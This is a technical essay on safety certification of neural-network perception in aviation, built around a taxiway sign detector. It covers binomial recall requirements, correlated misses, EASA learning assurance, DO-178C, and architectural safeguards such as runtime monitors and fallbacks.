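C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. The formula treats the images as twelve separate sensors that vote, and engineers already use the same calculation for redundant hardware.

Setting the result equal to 2 in 10,000 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate the target allows, about 0.124. This limit depends on the confirmation threshold.

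| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.17 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |

Pai considers thresholds from 5 to 7. (The limits Pai reads off a graph for 5 and 7 are slightly higher, at 0.177 and 0.087.) Pai then selects a threshold of 6 and rounds the miss rate down to 0.1, which means a recall of 0.9. The sign detector with the 90% figure therefore just meets the requirement.

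At a miss rate of 0.1, the largest term in the sum is the one for exactly seven misses:

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 in 100,000

The terms for eight to twelve misses add another 0.3 in 100,000, so the failure probability is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. On this calculation, the component misses about one sign in 20,000 even though its network misses one image in ten.

Pai writes the result as ten requirements. The component's rate of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 in 10,000. The network must miss no more than 10% of signs in testing, and its generalisation error must stay below 0.124. The gap between these last two limits allows for error in the test result and determines how many test samples Pai asks for.

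Dmitriev and colleagues had derived a looser requirement for the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image with a threshold of 5 detections. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when there are many trials, each with a small probability. Twelve trials with a probability near 0.2 do not meet those conditions, and Pai notes that they acknowledged the binomial as more precise. With the binomial formula, the same values give a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the target.

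This problem accounts for only part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.1. With a threshold of 5, the binomial limit would still have been about 0.17. The stricter threshold lowers the limit to 0.124, and Pai's margin accounts for the remaining reduction to 0.1.

### When the misses come together

The formula relies on the assumption that misses are independent. There is reason to doubt this because the network processes all twelve images within 1.2 seconds. In that time the aircraft moves 19 metres, but the sun's position, any dirt on the lens and any damage to the sign stay the same.

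Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in glare so strong that the network misses the sign in all twelve images. In the other 99% it misses 9.1% of images, independently. The average miss rate is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.10

so recall is still 0.9. But every encounter in glare now ends without an alert, and the failure probability is about 1 in 100, fifty times the target. With two signs on a four-hour flight, that comes to 5 missing alerts per 1,000 flight hours. The limit for the whole failure condition, including every hardware fault, is 1.

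This can happen even if the network still detects the sign in half of the images taken in glare. If its errors in those images are independent, it will make fewer than six detections in 39% of encounters with glare. If the average miss rate is still 0.1, the overall failure probability is then nearly twenty times the target.

Recall alone puts almost no constraint on how often the component fails. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per encounter. If the misses are spread so evenly that no encounter has more than two, the component never fails. If they always occur in groups of exactly seven, it fails in 1.2/7 of encounters, or 17%. The figure of 5 in 100,000 falls within this range because it assumes that misses are independent.

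Variation in the miss rate from one encounter to the next raises the failure probability, but variation within a single encounter is much less of a worry. The sign is smaller in the early images, so the network might miss it in 15% of the first six and 5% of the last six. If the errors are otherwise independent, the failure probability falls slightly, to about 3 in 100,000.

Research on other detectors suggests that clustering of this kind is normal. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes the standard tracking assumption that successive detections are independent as unrealistic, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. *Following the Flow* (2026), which studies small objects filmed by event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness), reports that existing detectors often produced hits in short bursts, separated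 by frequent periods with few hits.

A second look can help very little, as a small example from biology illustrates. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) describes a detector that correctly identified 79 of 95 hoverflies in a selected video frame. Earlier frames could have supplied the right answer for only one of the other 16. If errors had been independent from frame to frame, a single earlier frame would have contained a correct detection for about 13 of the 16. The study required more than one correct earlier detection to count a rescue, the sample is tiny, and the study describes its validation data as leaked, so the ratio should not be applied to airport signs. As in the glare example, though, there was no correct detection nearby to use.

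The FAA's rule treats failures as a single failure unless the developer can show that they are independent. If applied strictly, it would give the component no credit for having twelve chances to detect each sign. The failure probability would then be 0.1 per sign, 500 times the target. That is probably too harsh, since some misses depend on incidental details of one image, but the developer would have to demonstrate how many do.

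The design of the system does not remove the problem either. Cima and colleagues recommend limiting the learned part to single images and leaving anything that depends on time to conventional tracking. The sign detector has this structure, which makes the network easier to analyse. But the guarantees that Cima and colleagues describe for a network assume independently sampled inputs, and successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent. The confirmation step only counts detections, so it does not correct for any correlation between the images.

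### Setting requirements and verifying them

Pai acknowledges that the images are a correlated series, that the network's answers are correlated too, and that the condition for using the binomial is therefore not met, but argues that the formula serves to set the requirements, not to verify them. Developers have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences and may not use the binomial to argue that it passes.

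Pai also argues that the requirements are still valid because random misses lie between the best case, a network that is consistently right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. Requirements derived from random misses would therefore describe the worst tolerable behaviour, and any network that meets them would also meet the safety target.

The method works for the requirement on the component as a whole, which is that it should leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. If the developer tests this on complete encounters, with glare as common as it is in service, the network in the example will fail by a wide margin. The method then does no harm, because the developer discovers the failure before the aircraft flies.

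The network that is blind in glare still meets both requirements on the network, even on correlated data, because its recall is 0.9 and its generalisation error is 0.10. Testing with realistic sequences does not help if the test measures an average over images. Random behaviour lies between the best case and the worst, but so does this network, and it is worse than random. Pai's conclusion that the requirements meet the target by construction is therefore safe only if the developer directly verifies the requirement on the component, which is the target itself.

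Pai's list also includes a tolerable miss ratio, the proportion of misses among the twelve results, but this limit does not reliably catch the problem. Pai sets it at 0.187 by adding one standard deviation, 1.04, to the average number of misses, 1.2, and dividing by 12. If the limit applies to every encounter, it allows no more than two misses. The encounters in glare clearly violate it, but so would about one in nine encounters for a network with perfectly independent errors and a miss rate of 0.1. If the limit applies to the average, it is weaker than the requirement of 0.1 and adds nothing.

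The derived recall is therefore most useful as a planning figure. Since real misses tend to cluster, a network that misses more than 12.4% of images will almost certainly fail to meet the safety target, and the developer can reject it without further testing. If a network does better, the developer still has to show that it meets the target on whole encounters. This requires many different signs seen in many different conditions, not just thousands of images of a few signs.

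Developers could also write the requirement as a limit on how often the network cannot see the sign at all. If encounters in ordinary conditions already produce failures at a rate of 5 in 100,000, there is room for another 15 in 100,000, or about one encounter in 6,700, in which the sign is not visible to the network. This form of the requirement would draw attention to how often severe glare occurs, which average recall does not show.

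*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, sets a separate limit on dangerous sequences of errors for each perception condition. In one example, a car repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, therefore misjudges its speed, and turns left in front of it. The formula that connects single-frame errors to such a sequence can differ between conditions. For the sign detector, a developer could use the binomial in clear daylight and treat twelve misses in glare as one event.

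Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, raise the same objection to a single failure probability, which they say can hide weaknesses specific to a situation such as heavy rain. They divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate reliability, and the uncertainty of that estimate, separately for each. They weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure. Applied to a detector trained on driving images, this method reveals local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate masks.

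This would deal with the glare example if somebody had thought of glare when dividing up the domain. But Herd and colleagues still assume a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, and twelve images of one faded sign in good weather are no more independent than twelve images in glare. The developer would still have to count encounters instead of images within each situation.

### False alarms, robustness and automatic braking

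Pai's calculation covers only encounters in which a sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. Without false alarms, there is no reason to require six detections. If one detection were enough, the network could miss almost half of all images and still meet the target.

False alarms make that threshold unusable. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of images that contain none, with errors independent between images. With a threshold of one, about 11% of groups of twelve images would produce a false confirmation. A ten-minute taxi contains roughly 500 such groups, so the crew would get more than 50 false alerts. With a threshold of six, the chance for each group falls to about 1 in a billion. This figure also assumes independence, but a similar-looking sign on a service road would be in view for all twelve images and could cause repeated errors.

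Pai accepts that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The budget of 2 in 10,000 was meant to cover every malfunction of the learned component, but missed signs have used all of it. Pai suggests using a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes, to include false detections later.

The example also leaves out robustness, the network's ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal images. Pai assumes that the camera works normally and is firmly mounted, that no data are corrupted in transit, and that the pre-processing adds nothing unwanted. For future work, Pai proposes splitting the permitted generalisation error between failures of robustness and ordinary errors on new images. If a developer reserved 0.03 of the 0.124 for disturbed images, 0.094 would remain for the rest, and a network that misses 10% of normal images would no longer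 qualify. Disturbances may also last much longer than glare, as a scratched lens affects every sign the aircraft passes until somebody replaces it.

Automatic braking would change the severity rating from which the calculation starts. For comparison, in an earlier case study of a runway sign classifier, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann assigned development assurance level D (minor failures) to a version that only announces signs to the pilot, level C (major failures) to one that also makes emergency stops, and level A or B to an autonomous one. EASA does not yet accept level A or B for learned components.

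On the scale for large aeroplanes, moving from minor to major makes the safety objective a hundred times stricter. If missed signs kept the same share of that objective, the target would be 2 in a million per sign. In the binomial formula, the stricter target only halves the permitted miss rate, from 0.124 to about 0.06, so a recall of 94% would appear to be enough. But a network that detects nothing throughout 1% of encounters could also reach that recall, and it would exceed the new target by a factor of 5,000.

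## The case for judging learned components by their development

A network that misses a sign in low sun will miss it again whenever it receives the same image, and so will its copies in every other aircraft of the type. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French and Canadian research programme DEEL, quotes a definition from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 that seems to fit. An error is systematic if it follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. If the miss is a design error, the safety case should rest on how the developer specified, trained and checked the model.

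If a type of processor fails once in 100,000 hours, the failures are scattered across the fleet, and their rate is the most useful thing to know. But a network that fails in glare will fail at airports whose taxiways point towards the sunset, for every airline that taxis there at that hour. Averaging those failures over all flights doesn't help anyone work out what to fix.

The industry's standards committee takes this position in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of its draft standard. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and reserves random failure for the hardware. (A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known defects.)

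Delseny and colleagues disagree. They consider learned models stochastic by nature, with both random and systematic errors, and they want new standards that address both. Some of this randomness arises in training, where small changes in the data can produce a different model. But the developer picks one model, freezes it and installs it everywhere, which removes that randomness before the first flight. The remaining randomness is in whether the model meets a difficult input, and whether a coding error in ordinary software causes a failure also depends on the inputs it meets.

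### How DO-178C treats software

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) compares what it demands with what the developers of learned models can supply. A software team turns the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level ones detailed enough to code from. The team links each requirement to the one above it, to the code and to the tests. For example, if the braking controller must send its alert within a tenth of a second of a confirmed sign, an auditor can trace that requirement to the code that implements it and to the test that times the alert.

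The team tests the software with normal and abnormal inputs, then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody asked for. The development assurance level determines how many layers this work must cover. At level D the high-level requirements may be enough, while from level C upwards the objectives cover every layer.

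None of this produces a failure rate, because nobody can count the faults a team has missed. As Delseny and colleagues explain, the standards are based on the assumption that stricter rules let fewer faults through, and they allow the risk from the faults that remain.

A neural network breaks this chain in two places. Nobody wrote its rules, so the data is the nearest thing to a low-level requirement, according to Luettig and colleagues. The coverage measure also stops working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

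### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance. Under its definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the developer must do planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise and be robust. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

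The work begins with data requirements, which for the sign detector follow from the operational design domain and also state how accurate the labels must be. Delseny and colleagues regard the data set as part of the specification because words can't fully define the task. If the task is to detect pedestrians, the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs, and changing it to "person" creates another problem of definition. No Entry signs have an official design, but somebody still has to decide whether a badly faded one counts. Otherwise, the choice of training images will determine this by accident.

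In data management, the team collects and labels the images, checks them against the requirements, and keeps the final test images separate from the training images. It also records which data went into each version of the model, so that an investigator can trace a later anomaly to its origin. In their own project, Luettig and colleagues had one person gather the training and validation data, another the test data, and a third the data for checking robustness.

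During training, the team documents the settings, software and hardware it uses. To argue that the training environment reliably produces a safe model, the team has to qualify that environment. EASA prefers developers to rely on evidence about the finished model.

The team verifies the trained model on independent data that reflect the conditions of use. It measures the metrics it chose earlier, puts a numerical bound on generalisation, and disturbs the inputs to test robustness. If the detector does badly in low sun, the team revisits the data. The process is meant to correct errors that a failure rate would only record.

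The last step is to verify the model on its target hardware. The onboard computer may store the network's internal numbers with fewer digits and have less memory or processing power. The developer has to document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The sign detector must also deliver about ten results a second on that computer. If the hardware changes, the developer has to work out which objectives to demonstrate again.

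The development assurance level determines which objectives apply and how independent the checks must be. Luettig and colleagues applied the objectives to ADIMA, a learned system that identifies the light-emitting diode plugged into an aircraft computer from its voltage at different currents. They placed it at level D for cabin lighting and at level A for emergency lighting. They left 13 objectives or parts of objectives uncovered, but seven of these do not apply at level D, including the one for a numerical bound on generalisation. Some objectives at levels A and B also require the people who check the work to be independent of those who do it, which the small university team could not provide. They found the exercise similar to working with DO-178C, and noted that most objectives apply at every level.

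The sign detector would also be at level D, so EASA would not require its developer to provide a generalisation bound, although Pai's requirements include one.

EASA mostly sets objectives and leaves the methods open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for learning. Two teams could follow the same steps for the sign detector and collect quite different images.

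### EASA's limits by assurance level

EASA bars items at level A or B, and it allows unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without correct answers, only up to level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's caution to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and they expect the agency to revisit the limits as the techniques improve.

In a conventional design, developers can sometimes build a function from parts with lower levels, provided the parts are independent. EASA bans this reduction within a learned component, and Luettig and colleagues see no proof yet that learned parts stay independent. A developer with a level B function therefore cannot comply with the ceiling by splitting its learned component into two level C networks.

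The later texts seem to keep a ceiling, as CAE's account of NPA 2025-07 indicates, but its exact level is less clear because neither EASA's summary of that proposal nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions levels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the 2026 draft sets strict criticality limits for off-the-shelf models such as large language models. The draft's net safety benefit would loosen the rule against reductions.

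### The industry standard

ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324). Its first issue, as the committee presented it in August 2025, has a similar limit. It covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to level C, on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. It excludes information security and human factors. The functional hazard assessment still comes first, and if it leads to a level above C, the developer cannot use the standard.

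The draft's learned component resembles EASA's. It may contain several hardware and software items or form only part of one. Conventional system development applies up to the edge of the component, and the new process applies inside it. The objectives become more demanding as the effect on safety grows.

SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their approach as performance-based, and equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is hard to reconcile with their division of models into correct and incorrect. Ordinary code is correct if it does what its requirements specify for every input they cover. A "correct" sign detector would make no more than a permitted number of mistakes, so the committee still needs a way to determine that number.

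Publication of the standard has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion document of use cases, meant to show how to apply the standard, is due six months later.

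### Arguing from causes

An assurance argument provides the reasoning for believing that the aircraft is safe, which completed objectives alone do not. It breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and connects each to evidence and assumptions that a reviewer can examine.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a causal chain that such arguments can follow. A shortcoming in the data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose this insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. If post-processing does not compensate, the system behaves unsafely.

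For the sign detector, the chain might start with a training set that has few images with the sun behind the sign. The network comes to rely on the colour red, which glare washes out. An aircraft turns west at sunset, and the network misses the sign in all twelve images. The confirmation step then has no detections to count, so the crew gets no alert. The developer can break this chain by adding backlit images, changing the network, forbidding use in low sun, or fitting a check that recognises glare.

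Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, build an argument around the same idea. Their main claim is that the model's outputs satisfy certain guarantees whenever its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. To support it, they claim, among other things, that the safety requirements are complete, the data represent the conditions of use, and the labels are accurate. They then look for weaknesses in the argument. A measured error rate may be statistically imprecise, or it may be precise but irrelevant to the conditions of use. For example, if the developer photographed every sign at one airport, a narrow confidence interval is weak evidence of how the model will perform at other airports.

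Burton and Herd still use failure rates. They call a model acceptably safe if the probability of a violated guarantee is low enough, which is close to the calculation behind the generalisation error. Since nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs, they treat any measured rate as an approximation and use knowledge of causes to judge how far to trust it. This is more convincing than replacing the rate with knowledge of causes, because someone who knows that the detector fails in low sun still has to find out how often aircraft taxi towards the sun.

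It is hard to show that the list of causes is complete. Luettig and colleagues wrote an assurance argument for ADIMA's emergency-lighting version and marked the doubts they could not remove. They had exhaustively analysed what affects a diode's voltage curve, but could not establish which parameters were sufficient to define the operational design domain, and had no measure of whether their test data were sufficient. Showing completeness is probably harder for a camera on a taxiway, because its images vary far more than a single voltage curve.

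### When nothing has failed

An alert can be dangerous even if the network recognises every sign. Analysts can look for hazards of this kind with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then consider when each control action would be unsafe: if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they look for situations that could lead to these unsafe cases.

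Take one unsafe action of the braking system, an alert that comes too late for the crew to stop. On the figures in Pai's example, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs 66 metres to stop after an alert, of which 46 pass while the pilot reacts. Several situations could make the alert late:

- A parked vehicle hides the sign until the aircraft is 60 metres away. Even if the network recognises the sign instantly, there is too little room to stop.
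- The taxiway is slippery and the aircraft can slow down only half as fast. Braking takes 40 metres instead of 20, so the crew need 86 metres, but the system starts to recognise signs at 85.
- After several false alerts, the pilot takes 5 seconds to react instead of 3. The aircraft covers 77 metres before braking begins and needs 97 in total.

The camera, network and controller all work as intended in these situations, and recall could be 100%. Taxiing more slowly would help where better training would not. At 20 knots the crew would have enough room in each of the three situations taken alone, even after allowing 1.2 seconds for the twelve images. Pai's fault tree covers missing and unneeded alerts, but has no separate event for a late alert.

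STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot be used to estimate how often vehicles hide signs, and the analysts still have to think of that possibility themselves. It is best at finding requirements that a team concentrating on the network would overlook, such as the speed limit in this example.

### Is the remaining error small enough?

The main objection to this approach is that a team can do everything properly and still produce a model that is wrong too often. Delseny and colleagues show when this matters by comparing the model's uncertainty with the system's acceptable risk. The last column applies their three cases to the sign detector, with its target of 2 missed alerts in 10,000 sign encounters.

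| Model uncertainty compared with acceptable risk | What it demands of development | What it demands of the system | Example of missed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher | Stricter adherence to the standards cannot make the risk acceptable | A safeguard independent of the model that filters out its errors | 1 in 100 (blind in glare) |
| About the same | Developers must follow the standards, and model errors and engineering faults together must stay within the acceptable risk | The model may act directly on the dangerous event, with the usual protection against double or triple faults | 5 in 100,000 (independent misses) |
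| Much lower | Engineering faults dominate, so the existing standards are enough | No additional measure | 1 in 10 million (hypothetical) |

Good development can therefore be enough for the safety case only if the model's own errors are already rare enough. The developer also needs an estimate of the error rate to know which row applies. Delseny and colleagues find no practical way to guarantee such an estimate. Under a classical bound, a model with a complexity measure of 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵ training examples to bring the margin down to 10⁻⁵. They note that researchers have since proved tighter bounds in some cases.

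Supporters of learning assurance can reply that it already includes a performance requirement. Luettig and colleagues describe two approaches. The first passes safety needs down to the model as ordinary requirements, for example that it must recognise an object with a probability of 98%, and relies on development assurance to ensure that the model meets them. The second also puts a reliability figure for the model into the fault tree, which would require changes to the standards and a calculation method that does not yet exist. The first is easier to adopt, but someone still has to explain why a 2% failure rate is safe. That explanation requires either a calculation like Pai's, which has difficulties with clustered errors, or a system that can tolerate the errors.

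Supporters also point out that conventional software has the same gap, because nobody proves that the faults left in a level A program are rare enough. But regulators have long experience with software developed under DO-178C and almost none with models developed under learning assurance. The sign detector also has known errors at release.

Aviation has required numerical evidence before when performance depends on outside conditions. Luettig and colleagues give satellite navigation and automatic landing as examples. In one accepted test for landing systems, the developer has to complete at least 46 successful approaches. If there are no failures, this shows with 90% confidence that about 95% of approaches will succeed. They also note that a learned component's performance can deteriorate because the environment changes, even if its developers made no mistake. An error caused by a new type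 of sign installed years after approval would be hard to call a design error.

The most practical reply is to start where mistakes do little harm and build up experience. Collins Aerospace did this with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing compliance at level D. This is real progress for learning assurance, but a pilot can question a poor altitude recommendation before acting on it, whereas nothing prompts the crew to question the sign detector when it misses a sign.

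## The case for limiting the effects of errors through system design

A pilot who rejects a neural network's poor altitude recommendation keeps the mistake from affecting the flight. Simple, well-understood conventional equipment can sometimes do the same by blocking dangerous outputs or making them harmless, so the aircraft can be safe even if the network is often wrong.

The main advantage of limiting the effects of errors through system design is that the developer needs to know less about the model. A check that caught every dangerous output would protect the aircraft whatever the model's error rate, even on inputs that nobody anticipated. An imperfect check still helps a great deal. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output in 1 encounter in 100, and an independent check misses 1 in 1,000 of these outputs. A dangerous output then gets through once in 100,000 encounters, or once in 50,000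 if the network is twice as bad as its tests suggested. The developer can also verify the check with established methods. For the worst failure conditions, the developer needs some protection of this kind anyway, because aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

### Five ways to arrange the system

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines which established arrangements still work when one part is a neural network. The table applies five arrangements to a hypothetical function at development assurance level A, whose failure condition may occur once in a million encounters. The parts are assumed to fail independently.

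| Arrangement | How often the learned component may fail | Assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 1,000,000 | Learned component at A |
| Two channels, either of which is enough | 1 in 1,000 each | Lower levels only if the channels are demonstrably independent |
| Monitor that misses 1% of dangerous outputs | 1 in 10,000 | Monitor at A, learned component at C |
| Fallback that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000, if the system notices every failure | Fallback at A, learned component at C |
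| Output limit that makes the effect one class milder | 1 in 10,000 | Limiter at A, learned component at B |

In a single-channel design, the learned component has to meet the whole safety objective and the full assurance level by itself. Fenn and colleagues think this may be acceptable for low-risk functions, but probably not at moderate or higher levels of risk, because the industry has no accepted way to establish a learned component's failure rate or to assure its development. The sign detector can use roughly this arrangement because its failure would have only minor effects.

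If either of two redundant channels can trigger an alert, the alert is lost only when both miss a sign, so each channel can be allowed to miss far more often, but there are nearly twice as many false alerts. Requiring both channels to agree results in few false alerts but nearly twice as many misses. EASA lets separate learned components have different assurance levels but allows no reduction within a single component.

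Some designs have two channels without being redundant. One collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks are known to do badly. Only one channel is responsible at any moment, and if it fails, the other does not back it up. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the design as a single channel in which every part needs the full assurance level. The design's benefit is that the networks need much less memory and power than a complete table.

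A monitor checks the learned component's inputs or outputs and rejects the output if it detects a problem. In conventional practice, the monitor can be developed to level A and the function it monitors to only level C. Fenn and colleagues point out that a developer can take this credit only once, so a team that has already lowered the level for the whole system cannot lower it again for parts of that system. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the learned component in all operating conditions, and no failure of the component may disable the monitor. Isolating the monitor from the component may meet the second requirement. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether any monitor can meet the first, or whether the learned component can reach even level C.

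If the monitor and the network receive images from the same pre-processing software, an error in that software can cause both to fail, so the monitor may not catch the network's error. The developer has to give the monitor the raw images or develop the pre-processing software to level A as well.

Missed signs are harder to monitor for than false ones, because a miss produces no output to reject. The monitor would need other evidence that a sign is there, such as a map of closed taxiways and the aircraft's position. But if the map were complete and current, the system could use it to trigger the alert without a camera. More generally, Cima and colleagues suggest that a monitor able to detect every fault may have to be as complex as the function it monitors. The developer might then do better to put that effort into the function itself.

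A fallback takes over when the learned component stops working or a monitor rejects its output. Conventional designs can put the main function at level A and the backup at level C, and Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels for a learned component. They would combine the fallback with a monitor, since learned components have little ability to detect their own errors. The network may not be worth including if the fallback performs just as well, but if the fallback is cruder, the developer has to show that the aircraft can safely depend on it as often as the monitor will trigger it.

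Engineers call the combination of monitor, switch and fallback "runtime assurance". Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Cima and colleagues are more sceptical because there may be no simple safe state to fall back to. For example, a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but stopping on an active runway is dangerous. They would keep the network, its tracking algorithm and its input monitor together at a high assurance level, even if an outside monitor were added.

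A hard limit on the output leaves the error rate unchanged but makes false detections less harmful. Suppose the emergency braking system brakes automatically, but never harder than 2 metres per second squared, a third of the deceleration in Pai's example. From 30 knots the aircraft stops in 59 metres. This fits within the 66 metres left after the twelve images because the system does not wait 3 seconds for the pilot. A false detection then causes a gentle stop, which might rank as minor where a violent one would rank as major. In that case the permitted rate of false detections would be a hundred times higher, but the limit would not help with missed signs.

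Two related methods from road vehicles have similar gaps. One enlarges the box that a detector draws around an object by enough to guarantee that the whole object is inside, but this doesn't help if the detector misses the object. The other replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value, such as the friction of a slippery surface. Fenn and colleagues note that this fails when the network gives a wrong estimate with high confidence. They also consider a version that tolerates more uncertainty in situations that appear low-risk, but think it unlikely to be acceptable for the more critical functions because it uses up margins meant for unforeseen conditions.

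### Two landing systems

*The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, a paper by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén from Mälardalen University and Saab, examines a fictional landing aid called the Smart Eye. The Smart Eye uses neural networks to find runway lights, markings and surfaces in fog, and reports to the pilot which ones it has found. The pilot must see certain of these objects to descend below the decision height, and again to descend below 100 feet.

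| Failure condition | Severity | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No reference object found by the decision height | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| Reference object lost below the decision height | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reference object lost below 100 feet | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Reference object matched to the wrong known object | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

In the first three cases, the pilot breaks off the landing. In the last, the pilot cannot notice the error and may fly into the ground. Forsberg and colleagues guard against this with a conventional cross-check that compares each detected object with a database of known objects at that runway and ignores any that do not match. In their fault tree, a wrong object reaches the pilot only if the network makes a mistake and the database entry is also corrupt or out of date. Most of the network's mistakes therefore count as losses, for which the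 limits are a hundred to a million times looser.

That AND gate may understate the risk. The system uses the aircraft's own position to work out where a detected light is, so an error in that position could match the light to its neighbour even if the network and the database are both right. Forsberg and colleagues put no failure rates in this tree, so no calculation supports the 10⁻⁹ target.

The fault tree for losses uses invented failure rates. With these rates and no redundancy, the design meets the minor and major targets but not the hazardous one. The paper therefore adds a second complete system on standby and proposes splitting detection between two networks. One detects lights, mostly using a low-light camera, and the other detects surfaces and markings, mostly using infrared. The pilot can continue the landing using either network's results. The paper does not validate this design.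 Because the design's overall assurance level is A, EASA's current ceiling would require the networks to have a lower level, with a level A cross-check on their outputs.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) calculate a failure probability for a runway detector that the company Xwing trained on real and synthetic images. They first break down the functions of an autonomous aircraft. An erroneous pitch angle would be catastrophic, so its probability is limited to 10⁻⁹ per approach. An erroneous latitude would be hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Failing to detect the runway ranks only as major, which gives the detector level C and a limit of 10⁻⁴.

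Several layers separate this detector from the controls. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners of the runway and tracks the corners from image to image. A health monitor then checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the runway is the expected one, whether the corners are geometrically plausible and whether the position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft can also compare the calculated position with satellite and inertial navigation, and with the airport's instrument landing system.

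To estimate how often the detector fails, Durand and colleagues varied the distance and glide angle and used an algorithm that picks the most informative cases to test. They deliberately stopped it early, after 33 rounds, to show what a developer can do about a poor result. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. They suggest switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. Under the spread of distances they assumed, this excludes about 18% of cases.

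The calculation covers only the detector, so the layers around it may make the aircraft safer than the figure indicates. But if the developer has already relied on those layers to justify the major rating, it cannot count them again to excuse a detector that misses its limit.

### Recognising inputs outside the design domain

The 2-mile restriction is easy to enforce because the aircraft can measure its distance to the runway as a single number. EASA expects developers to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and to ensure that the component still works on them or that the system stays safe without it. If the inputs are a few sensor values, a monitor can do little more than compare each value with its permitted range.

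Nobody can list permitted ranges for the hundreds of thousands of values in an image, because real scenes make up a tiny and irregular part of all the images a camera could produce. Cima and colleagues therefore describe ways of reducing an image to a few numbers, such as its brightness, contrast and texture, and checking whether these are unusual. An unusual number is evidence that the image is unlike the training data. Ordinary numbers are much weaker evidence that the image resembles the training data, since a sign half covered in snow may have normal brightness and contrast. Brightening a dark image helps little, because it restores the usual average brightness but not the lost detail.

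A more powerful method is to train a second network to compress images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. But this monitor is also a learned component, and it is hard to say what it responds to. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system whose designers included such a network but did not trust it to enforce safety.

### What monitors catch and what they cost

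A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, which belong in different branches of the fault tree. Accepting a wrong output causes a malfunction, while rejecting a correct one causes the loss of a working function. Rejecting a wrong output also causes a loss, but the system can warn the crew about it. For the traffic detector that advises a pilot, such a warning reduces the severity of a missed threat from hazardous to minor. The scale for large aeroplanes would then allow losses with a warning to be 10,000 times as frequent as losses without one.

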